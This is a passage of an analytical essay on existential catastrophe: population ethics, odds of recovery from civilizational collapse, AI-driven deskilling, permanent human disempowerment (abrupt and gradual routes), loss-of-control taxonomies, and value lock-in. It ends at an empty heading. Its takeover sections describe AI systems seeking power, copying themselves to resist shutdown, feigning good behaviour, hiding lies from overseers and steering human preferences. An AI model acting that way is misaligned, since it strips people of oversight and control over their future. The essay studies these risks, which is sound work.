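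*Alignment and succession* rejects the comparison and defends people's right to protect themselves and their lineage even if somebody "proved" that another arrangement would be better. One reader asks whether AI developers could use the same reasoning to ignore arguments against replacing humanity. Killing eight billion people would be a monstrous crime even if their successors flourished, but a right to resist replacement does not settle how much value would be lost.

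### Why extinction may not be the worst case

The calculations so far fit best with *totalism*, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Even totalists can rank some outcomes below extinction. If a permanent dictatorship made people so miserable that the future was worth −50 units, the loss would be 150 units, compared with 100 for extinction with no replacement.

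Extinction may not be enormously bad according to other views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. *Person-affecting* views hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be worse off, so the harm of a painless extinction might be little more than what those alive at the time would lose. Greaves says only that the badness of extinction is less clear on such views.

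Some people also give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. Suppose the future would contain 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. A totalist values it at 100. Someone who counts suffering six times as heavily values it at zero, and anyone who gives suffering even more weight would consider a painless extinction an improvement. Others reach a similar conclusion because of the harm that humans do to animals.

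Greaves expects people with these views to still regard some outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. On a view that gives suffering enough weight, a pandemic that left every later generation in much worse conditions could be worse than one that killed everybody.

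## Civilizational collapse without recovery

Anyone estimating the chance of recovery from a collapse first has to decide what must be restored before civilization can have a good long-term future again.

### What has to come back

In *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2020) points out that "recovery" could refer to economic output, political institutions or values, and that some of these may return without the others. For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable future, not the return of today's institutions or technologies.

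Suppose that the population grows again after a collapse. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that people remain farmers forever, a 10 percent chance that they rebuild factories from old designs but never revive science, and a 30 percent chance that they regain both industry and science but then ruin themselves with weapons like ours. In the remaining 50 percent of cases, they reach lasting safety, meaning that no later catastrophe is likely to end civilization.

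| What has to come back | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| A large, stable population | 100% |
| Industry | 90% |
| Industry and science | 80% |
| A civilization that reaches lasting safety | 50% |

The last standard is stricter than it looks, because our own civilization hasn't reached lasting safety either. Suppose it had a 60 percent chance of doing so before the collapse, and only a safe future has any value. If the collapse lowers that chance to 50 percent, about 17 percent of expected value is lost, which is too little to be existential at either of Greaves's thresholds. If it lowers the chance to 5 percent, the loss is about 92 percent and would be existential at both. The survivors' prospects should therefore be compared with ours, not with certain success. Population and industry are easier to measure, but they matter here mainly as steps toward a good future.

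### How long rebuilding might take

Luisa Rodriguez estimated the odds of recovery in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, and later published it with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She considers losses of 90 to 99.9 percent of the population, the larger of which would leave about 8 million people today. She assumes that the survivors live through the first decades but lose industry and farming, so their descendants start again as hunter-gatherers.

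Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez expects it to return quickly if the climate is suitable. Industry took roughly another 10,000 years and arose only once. If Britain industrialized about when expected, industrializing again would also take about 10,000 years on average. If Britain was lucky, with only a 10% chance of industrializing that soon, the average is about 90,000 years.

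Rodriguez then estimates how much faster or slower the survivors would be than their ancestors.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The best guess for recovery time is then 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

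The last step is to compare these times with the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. Rodriguez's percentages match a simple formula. If recovery takes *T* years on average and the yearly chance of natural extinction is *h*, the chance of recovering in time is 1/(1 + *hT*). The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *h* is below 1 in 870,000, which gives a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery. Our own species has a shorter record, which only shows that *h* is below about 1 in 14,000. With that figure, the chance in the pessimistic case is 32 to 93 percent, though these odds are lower because the record is shorter, not because there is evidence of greater danger.

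Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without that factor, the pessimistic range becomes 10,000 to 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery at the higher extinction rate drops to between 8 and 58 percent. At the lower rate, the chance is still at least 84 percent.

The formula also assumes that any population that avoids extinction will eventually recover. It estimates whether the survivors have enough time to do so, but not whether something would permanently stop them.

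### Evidence from past declines

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined archaeological records from 16 regions over 30,000 years. The study used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population, fitted a growth curve for each region, and counted as downturns the periods when the index was significantly below the curve. It found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. About 31 percent lasted 50 years or less, and 19 percent lasted more than 500. Only 31 percent lasted 100 to 500 years, the range sometimes given as the usual recovery time.

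A downturn ended when the index was no longer significantly below the expected curve, so its length is not the time the population took to recover. In 86 percent of cases, the index was still lower at the end of a downturn than at its start, and another downturn often began before the population had fully recovered.

These cases are weak evidence about a global collapse. Only about a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half, whereas Rodriguez considers losses of at least 90 percent. When one region declined, people elsewhere could move in or bring seeds and tools, but after a global collapse there would be no outsiders to help. Prehistoric survivors already knew how to feed themselves without machines and had no industry to rebuild. We also could not find a permanent global collapse in our own past, because no industrial civilization would exist to look for it.

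Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns withstood them better and recovered more fully. A global civilization that has never had to rebuild might therefore be less resilient. But the study calculates frequency by dividing the number of downturns so far by the length of the current one, so shorter downturns automatically get a higher frequency, which may explain some of the correlation.

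Larger collapses are only slightly more informative. People rebuilt complex societies after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome, but MichaelA (2020) notes in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* that Rome fell gradually and that many parts of the world were unaffected.

### What could stop the survivors

The philosopher Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk, discussed in MichaelA's post, that survivors of a collapse might regain farming but not industry. Many societies developed farming independently, but only one industrialized independently, even though China and Bengal seemed to have most of what industrialization required. Industry may therefore have been a "lucky shot".

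MichaelA replies that industry may have spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to develop it independently. In the comments on the post, David Manheim adds that survivors, unlike earlier societies, would know such progress was possible because they would know that people once had flying machines. Historians disagree about how lucky Britain was, and one industrial revolution is too little evidence to settle the question. Manheim's reply is more persuasive because it would hold even if the original revolution was a fluke, as long as survivors remember it or can learn about it.

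**Fuels and ores.** We have already used much of the coal, oil and metal ore that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might lack the materials that made the first one possible. Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018, one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, and melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities. Most of the easily accessible volcanic sulfur is gone, but survivors could extract sulfur from pyrite, a common mineral, though the chemistry is harder.

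These replies show how industry could restart, but not that it could grow as large as ours. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year when fitted with a generator, while the average American's way of life takes about 90,000 a year. The coal could also be gone by the time of a collapse, and scrap metal corrodes, although some iron and steel would last for thousands of years. Depletion would probably make rebuilding slower and more expensive, but the claim that it would make rebuilding impossible is conjecture, at least for a first collapse.

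Rodriguez became more worried about permanent stagnation after writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez's estimate that farming would return quickly depends on a suitable climate, so this objection undermines the first step of the recovery.

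One reply is that warming would have to ruin farming nearly everywhere to prevent recovery, since survivors could move to places where crops still grew. Rodriguez doesn't estimate how likely such extreme warming is. The evidence that warming would persist is much stronger than the evidence that it would prevent farming for as long as it lasted.

**Lost knowledge.** People can forget how to make useful technologies even when examples survive. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially vulnerable because most students learn a skill less well than their teachers, and a small group has few students who surpass their teachers.

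Rodriguez's main reply is that we have far more books than those societies did. There are about 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. In a dry climate, books can last for centuries. Survivors could learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry from them, but books are a poor substitute for practical training in surgery or toolmaking. Old machines would make up for some of that missing training. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors who found one could use it to make more.

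Survivors would probably lose many skills, but they are much less likely to lose all the basic knowledge needed to rebuild. The danger is greater if recovery is slow, because books decay and the people who could explain them die.

**Repeated collapses.** A rebuilt civilization could collapse again, with fewer resources left after each attempt. Only one attempt has to reach lasting safety, but further attempts help little if each has a much lower chance of success than the one before. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) finds that the share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results of its simulations. However, such a model can't be checked against real cases, because nobody has observed a series of global collapses.

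### Whether the rebuilt world would be as good

Jebari also asked how similar a rebuilt civilization would be to one that had never collapsed. Even if it regained all our technology, its values might be worse. Suppose our future was worth 100 units before the collapse, the survivors have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding, and failure is worth nothing. If the rebuilt future would be as good as ours, the expected value after the collapse is 90. If worse values would make it worth only 60, the expected value is 0.9 × 60 = 54. Of the 46 units lost, the risk of failing to rebuild accounts for 10 and the worse values for 36.

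Manheim thinks that market economies and fairly democratic governments would tend to return because people have found no clearly better alternatives. MichaelA is less confident, because democracy might do well in today's world but badly in one where most countries had stayed industrialized under Soviet-style governments and could cooperate against the few democracies. Rodriguez expects many institutions and values to survive a collapse, since some have already lasted for centuries or millennia. If so, bad values would survive as well as good ones.

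All of this is conjecture, since we have only one modern history to learn from. A rebuilt civilization could also have better values than ours, perhaps because it had learned from the collapse.

### When AI is the cause

An AI system could cause a collapse by helping someone design a pathogen. The survivors would then face much the same problems as after any other pandemic, but recovery could be harder if people had relied on AI for skills they no longer practiced.

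Some evidence suggests that people lose skills this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who routinely used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they later worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they had used AI. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop.

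A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before they used AI and 30.0 percent after it was removed. But the sample was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations after the AI was removed.

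*AI Debris* (2026) warns that removing an AI system doesn't bring back the skills it displaced, because an organization may no longer have trained staff or the practical knowledge they once shared. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how this could become permanent. Let *H* be human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

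d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, is a small ability to learn without any existing skill. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.8 as long as AI is less than 80 percent as capable as human experts, but drops to about 0.16 when AI reaches 90 percent. These thresholds come from the model, not from observations of any society.

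Park and colleagues conclude that a population that had lost nearly all its skill would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α, to relearn it. Their equation implies a much faster recovery if the AI systems are gone, because nobody could delegate to them. *D* would then be 0, and skill would rise from 0 to 0.5 in about 4.6/α. They estimate α at 0.013 from school test scores in 15 countries. If that is a yearly rate, skill would take about 350 years to reach 0.5, compared with their timescale of about 7,700 years. Both delays would be disastrous for the survivors but not permanent.

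The medical studies followed doctors who had already trained without AI. If two generations of farmers or engineers had never worked without it, there might be nobody left to teach the survivors how to do so. Printed books would help, but only if people had kept them instead of relying on AI for the same information. No country has gone through such a change, so any estimate of its effect on recovery is a guess.

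Sienicki and Sienicki describe how power, water and transport could fail together if they all depended on the same AI system. People might have the authority to switch the system off but no workable way to manage without it. They recommend independent backups, staff who keep the necessary skills, and regular tests of the changeover to manual operation.

Dependence on infrastructure that only AI can run is more likely to make a collapse deadly than permanent. If the power grid failed, many people could die within months, including those with the skills to rebuild. But the survivors could start with simpler machines instead of running the old grid. During the Bosnian War, for example, civilians built floating generators from car parts. Survivors would have much more trouble if they also lacked the knowledge to build such machines. Good evidence shows that connected systems can fail together,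 but there is none about rebuilding after losing infrastructure that only AI could run.

Some AI systems might keep running after the collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shutting down one copy of a system may not stop an activity that involves many copies on different machines. The remaining copies might continue to disrupt communications or keep control of factories that the survivors needed. Most would stop when their electricity or spare parts ran out, but a system that could maintain its own power supply and hardware could obstruct people for much longer.

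A surviving AI system could also speed up rebuilding by explaining old manuals, helping repair machines and teaching skills that are hard to learn from books. This help might last only until the computers wore out, but it would come when the survivors needed it most. They might refuse it if they blamed AI for the collapse. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology would last, because every group would have to keep to it indefinitely, and people who rejected only AI could still rebuild industry as their ancestors did.

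Both possibilities are conjecture. Which is more likely depends on what the surviving AI systems are built to do and who controls them. If nobody could control them and they prevented rebuilding indefinitely, the survivors would have lost both their civilization and their influence over the future.

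## Permanent disempowerment of humanity

People can lose their influence over the future without society collapsing. Farms, power stations and hospitals might keep working, perhaps better than before, while AI systems make the decisions that determine civilization's future. This is permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Otherwise, they are relying on AI systems in an arrangement they can still end.

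### Delegation that people can withdraw

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, since they may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a parliament that lets an AI system draft the national budget has only delegated a task if members can reject the draft, the finance ministry still employs economists who could write another, and several companies sell competing systems.

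Forty years later, the law is the same, but the economists have retired, the competing AI systems all run on one underlying model, and nobody in parliament can tell a sound budget from a ruinous one. Members still have the authority to vote no, but they are no longer able to use it. Pensions and hospitals would go unfunded if they did, so they never do. One country in this position could hire economists from another, but not if every country had done the same.

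People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Thousands of AI systems might each obey their owners but trade with one another too quickly for anyone to follow, leaving nobody in charge of the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a loss of control can come from a poor balance between how well a system's goals match people's and how wide a range of situations it can handle, not only from a single failure.

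*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment". *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Permanent disempowerment here means disenfranchisement with no realistic way back. If a human dictator took power from almost everyone, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be shaping civilization.

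### The abrupt route

The best-known argument that AI systems might seize power comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith states six premises about what will happen by 2070:

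1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
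5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

AI systems may seek power because money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal. They could disempower humanity even if no single system ruled the world. Carlsmith compares our possible position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in the world's future even though no single human controls it.

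Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Carlsmith assigns 65, 80 and 40 percent to the first three premises, which gives about 21 percent. His overall estimate in 2021 was about 5 percent, so the last three premises have a combined probability of roughly one in four. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. He calls these numbers unstable and warns that long arguments can bias them downward, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability.

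The step from the fourth premise to the fifth separates a global catastrophe from a permanent one. After a trillion dollars of damage, people might still shut the systems down, recall products and pass new laws. Carlsmith thinks such corrections might well be enough. He notes that countries have held back from some technologies, including human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power.

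### Whether losing power would destroy most of the future's value

Carlsmith says relatively little about the sixth premise. Anyone who expects AI systems to create a good future could reject it. One reason for such optimism is the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds would discover the same correct values and act on them. Carlsmith doubts this, since a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Another possible reason is that the AI systems might happen to be conscious or share some of our values, which raises the question of how valuable AI successors would be.

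Suppose that a future under human control has an expected value of 60 units, because people might also ruin it, and that extinction is worth nothing. Suppose also that an AI-controlled future has a 30 percent chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth 5. Its expected value is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = 27.5, so disempowerment destroys about 54 percent of the expected value. By Greaves's test, that loss is existential if the threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. The loss would reach 90 percent only if the chance of the good AI future were about 1 percent or less. The sixth premise is therefore fairly secure for someone pessimistic about AI-controlled futures, but much less so for someone merely unsure about them.

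*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that several of Bales's kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. It also examines a leading mathematical result on power-seeking that treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI system could seek that kind of power out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity, so proving that AI systems tend to keep their options open would not show that they would disempower humanity.

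Carlsmith restricts the argument to disempowerment that people did not intend. Humanity might eventually decide to share power with conscious, cooperative AI systems, and that might be the right decision, but he wants people to understand what is at stake before they make it. If people deliberately gave up all their influence and kept no way to take it back, they would still be permanently disempowered, whether or not the future turned out well.

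### The gradual route

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they contrasted it with the sudden loss of control in scenarios like Carlsmith's. In their account, people could lose their influence through a long series of small improvements in AI, even if no AI system tried to take over. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that need would disappear if AI systems could do the same work better and more cheaply.

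Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Once AI systems can do nearly every job at lower cost, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers then lose their income and can no longer pressure companies by threatening to strike. Companies may also sell more to each other and less to households, so consumers have less effect on what the economy produces.

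Overall employment shows little sign yet of AI replacing human workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. Employment had fallen, however, among younger American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. These findings are weak evidence about a world where AI does almost everything, because companies can replace many junior staff and still depend on people.

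Culture could change in a similar way. Most of the stories, arguments and friendships that shape people's beliefs now come from other people. If most of them came from AI systems, beliefs could spread widely without serving the people who held them. The report describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved toward the views the chatbot suggested. According to the report, some AI companion apps also have tens of millions of active users. These findings show that AI can already take part in forming opinions and relationships, but they don't show that whole cultures would drift away from human interests.

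Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and this gives citizens leverage. A government that could tax AI-run companies, automate its offices and defend itself with autonomous weapons would need citizens much less. A general strike would not stop production, and there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they also depend less on their taxpayers. Some of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so losing this kind of leverage doesn't always destroy representative government.

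The three changes reinforce each other. Wealthy AI-run companies can pay for lobbying and media, governments can write rules that favor the companies that fund them, and citizens who get their news from AI systems may not object. Competition also makes it hard to opt out, because a country that kept human officials and soldiers for the sake of its citizens might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

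### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument for disempowerment "unconvincing as stated" because, even if people lost their wages, a small fraction of them would by default continue to own capital and receive a large income from it. These shareholders would also have selfish reasons to keep control of their companies. They could vote out managers who neglected their interests, and they would not need the rest of humanity to cooperate.

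To see what ownership would preserve, suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, 60 from wages and 40 from capital. The poorer 90 percent of people earn 45 units in wages and receive another 4 from the tenth of the capital they own, for a total of 49. Then AI makes the economy ten times larger, and all income comes from capital. If ownership doesn't change, the same people receive 100 of the 1,000 units. Their income roughly doubles, but their share falls from 49 percent to 10 percent. A small group of owners would hold most of the remaining influence. This would be a serious concentration of power, but it would not disempower humanity as a whole.

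Defenders of the gradual account reply that the owners could lose control too. Legal ownership depends on the state's willingness to enforce it, and shareholders may not understand what AI-run companies are doing. Even a fund that holds shares in every listed company might miss much of the growth in a rapidly changing economy. Suppose people effectively control 90 percent of all assets, and that these grow by 5 percent a year while the rest grow by 10 percent. People would lose their majority after about 47 years, but they might not notice that anything was wrong, because their own assets would have grown tenfold. Owners who did notice could invest in the faster-growing companies, however, and the argument needs some reason why they wouldn't.

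Critics also point out that a large majority of voters could elect a legislature that taxed AI companies or broke them up. But governments respect election results partly because they would otherwise face strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers, and on the gradual account citizens lose the power to impose these consequences. Voting is therefore a good reason to expect that people could stop the process early, but a weaker reason to expect that they could reverse it later.

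*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that giving everyone a loyal AI adviser to warn them of disempowerment in time would help a little, but points out that states and corporations would have AI systems too. In its example, individuals start with 60 percent of the total ability to pursue goals, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. If AI doubled what individuals could do but quadrupled what corporations and states could do, the individuals' share would drop to 120 out of 280, or 43 percent, so they would have less influence despite being twice as capable. However, the example treats corporations and states as rivals of the people who run them. If those people had honest advisers and remained in charge, some of the extra capability would be theirs.

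Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment depends on what would happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Critics of the idea think at least some people would keep power. Defenders think competition could still lead to outcomes that no owner had chosen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds a different version more interesting, in which the AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those people intended.

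*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI systems became excellent at most jobs but still needed people for a few essential ones, those people could strike. The gradual account explains well why institutions might need most people less, but it gives weaker grounds for thinking that *nobody* would keep enough power to change course.

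### What would prevent a return

After an abrupt takeover, the main obstacle to recovery would be active opposition from the AI system. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist cleanup. An AI system might copy itself onto an unknown number of computers, so that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every machine it might be on. It might also behave well until people had no hope of resisting it. Punishing a system for lying can teach it to avoid only lies that people would detect, so an early success in correcting it could be misleading.

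If humanity loses power gradually, there may be no opponent to defeat, and people would have lost both the leverage to change institutions and the competence to run them afterward. Doctors can lose some skill after working with AI, although the evidence is mixed. People may also stop questioning AI output, which would give them little practice at judging when to overrule it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

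On both routes, the speed of change affects whether people can respond in time. If AI systems go from easily controlled to uncontrollable within two years, a law that takes five years to pass will come too late. But slow change doesn't guarantee an effective response. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that a consensus about global warming began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

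To regain control, people would have to recognize the problem, agree to act, overcome any resistance and then manage without the AI systems. The table gives invented probabilities for each step, assuming the previous steps succeeded.

| Step | Ordinary delegation | After an abrupt takeover | After long dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the problem | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Agree to act | 60% | 90% | 30% |
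| Overcome resistance | 90% | 2% | 40% |
| Manage without the systems | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **Regain control** | **39%** | **about 1%** | **about 1%** |

The takeover is nearly permanent because of one step, defeating the opponent, and success there would greatly improve people's chance of regaining control. Long dependence makes every step harder, and even a perfect solution to any one problem would leave that chance at 6 percent or less. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* has a headline suggesting that gradual disempowerment may be the hardest scenario to stop. That is plausible of its later stages, but early on people would still have their leverage and skills, and nobody would be fighting them.

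### Comfort, guardians and a loss that ends

People could be disempowered even if the AI systems that run the world treat them generously. Everyone could be rich, healthy, happy and safe, and free to do anything except influence the course of civilization. In Bales's terms, these people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Their disempowerment would be permanent if they could not regain their influence.

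Permanent disempowerment can leave people comfortable and still be an existential catastrophe, depending on what the AI systems do with the rest of the future. If the whole future is worth 90 units under AI control, compared with 100 under human control, the loss is too small to count as one. The loss would be large enough if the systems kept ten billion people in luxury on Earth but filled the rest of the galaxy with something worthless. The people would notice no difference between the two cases, so their welfare is poor evidence of the size of the loss.

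A rich but powerless population could not change course even if everyone in it agreed. Most people today also have almost no individual influence over civilization, and they don't consider this a catastrophe. But while a single voter among 100 million rarely changes anything, voters can change things together, and humanity can abandon a policy that turns out badly.

A harder case is a guardian, an AI system that governs the world but would hand power back if people asked. If it would, asking is a realistic way to regain influence, so people have delegated power rather than lost it. They don't need to be able to force the guardian to comply. Bales mentions a view on which the ability to control people can amount to domination even if nobody uses it. By that standard, an unaccountable guardian might dominate people without permanently disempowering them.

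The guardian's promise to return control on request is less reassuring if the guardian also influences what people want. Bales notes that AI systems could steer civilization indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. If a guardian raised every child to feel grateful, people might never ask for control back. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the guardian would comply with a request, but only a 50 percent chance that people will ever be independent enough to make one if they have reason to. The chance that they regain control when they need it is then 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. People would also have to be able to govern themselves afterward. A guardian could improve these odds by teaching them how, letting rival systems advise them, and accepting limits that it could not later remove.

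Suppose humanity loses its influence for 300 years and then regains it. As with a dictatorship, whether the loss was permanent depends on people's chance of escape at the time. If they had a steady 0.5 percent chance of regaining power each year, the loss had about a 22 percent chance of lasting at least 300 years, but it was never permanent, even though a dozen generations lived under it. If only a fluke saved them, such as a solar storm that destroyed machines that would otherwise have ruled indefinitely, they had been permanently disempowered and were then rescued.

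Even if humanity regains power, it may not be able to achieve everything it once could have. If the AI systems had irreversibly used up 40 percent of the resources within humanity's reach, people would regain control of only the other 60 percent, so part of the loss would be permanent even though the disempowerment had ended.

### Where return stops being realistic

Researchers studying loss of control have recently tried to distinguish accidents that people can contain from those they can't. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. It also defined three degrees of failure.

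| Degree | Can people contain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Yes, easily | A coding system deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of essential infrastructure until people take it offline |
| Strict loss of control | No | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded. The other four were strict, and all of them involved extinction. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so their scale has no example of the outcome in which people survive but cannot regain control.

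Stix and colleagues rated each scenario by severity and by persistence, which means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They based both ratings on the same estimate of economic cost, using a logarithmic scale where $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. A scenario therefore cannot combine low severity with high persistence. A takeover that made everyone richer would show no economic damage, even if nobody could ever reverse it. Persistence also differs from recoverability. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. People might switch off an AI system within a day and still never recover from the pathogen it had released.

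The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term "loss of control" only to cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Disempowerment is permanent only when regaining control is impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses this distinction as the main division among incidents. Those where regaining control is extremely costly need a response plan, while people can only try to prevent those where it is impossible. He adds that even a loss of control that lasts indefinitely would not always be catastrophic.

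People could still reverse gradual disempowerment in its early stages, but they may have no realistic way back once they have lost essential skills or cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. Gruetzemacher's description includes these conditions, although he lists gradual disempowerment among the extremely costly cases, which implies that it is reversible. The report's section on loss of control deals with AI systems that actively undermine control, and leaves passive loss of control through overreliance on AI partly to a separate section on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds, and defines loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control". That wording suits gradual disempowerment better, because people can lose the ability to regain control without anyone blocking them.

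Recovery can go from "extremely costly" to effectively "impossible" while people remain physically able to switch the AI systems off. Suppose that switching off the world's AI systems would at first cause a week of disruption, after 20 years would halve everyone's income, and after 40 years would starve a third of the population. Most people might accept the week of disruption, and some would accept the loss of income, but hardly anyone would vote for the famine. At some point, people would become very unlikely to accept the harm and recovery would stop being realistic, even if nothing dramatic happened that year. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when it occurs, especially in advance. A regulator could still measure how much harm a temporary shutdown would cause and whether that harm was increasing.

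## Lock-in of values and institutions

Humanity could keep control of its future and still lose most of what that future could be worth. This could happen if the people in charge fixed bad values or institutions in place and AI systems faithfully carried out their owners' wishes for a very long time. Nobody would have to die, and the AI systems would not have to disobey.

### What counts as lock-in

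*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of civilization as locked in when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run gives way to much less uncertainty. Suppose that ten religions each have a 10 percent chance of dominating the world a million years from now. A world government then adopts one of them and builds AI systems to protect it, which raises that religion's chance to 95 percent. The lock-in happens at that point, even if daily life hasn't changed. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about *global value lock-in*, when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt any others.

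The probabilities in this definition are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather. Under this definition too, a secret lock-in happens at the time of the takeover.

Ord says instead that key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who has the ability to make a change. Suppose a regime's AI guards could overthrow it at any moment, but their makers designed them never to try. Change in that world is clearly improbable, but it is hard to say whether it is possible. The drawback of their definition is that it does not distinguish a ruler who hastily makes personal opinions permanent from a society that has debated its values for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen to a new argument.

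In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this the best definition available but prefers to speak of *persistent path-dependence*. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. The term "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, which doesn't fit rulers who could change course but never do. It also suggests that nothing will change. But if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change dramatically over time, and the future could still be much better or worse depending on which country it was.

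### How AI could hold a goal in place

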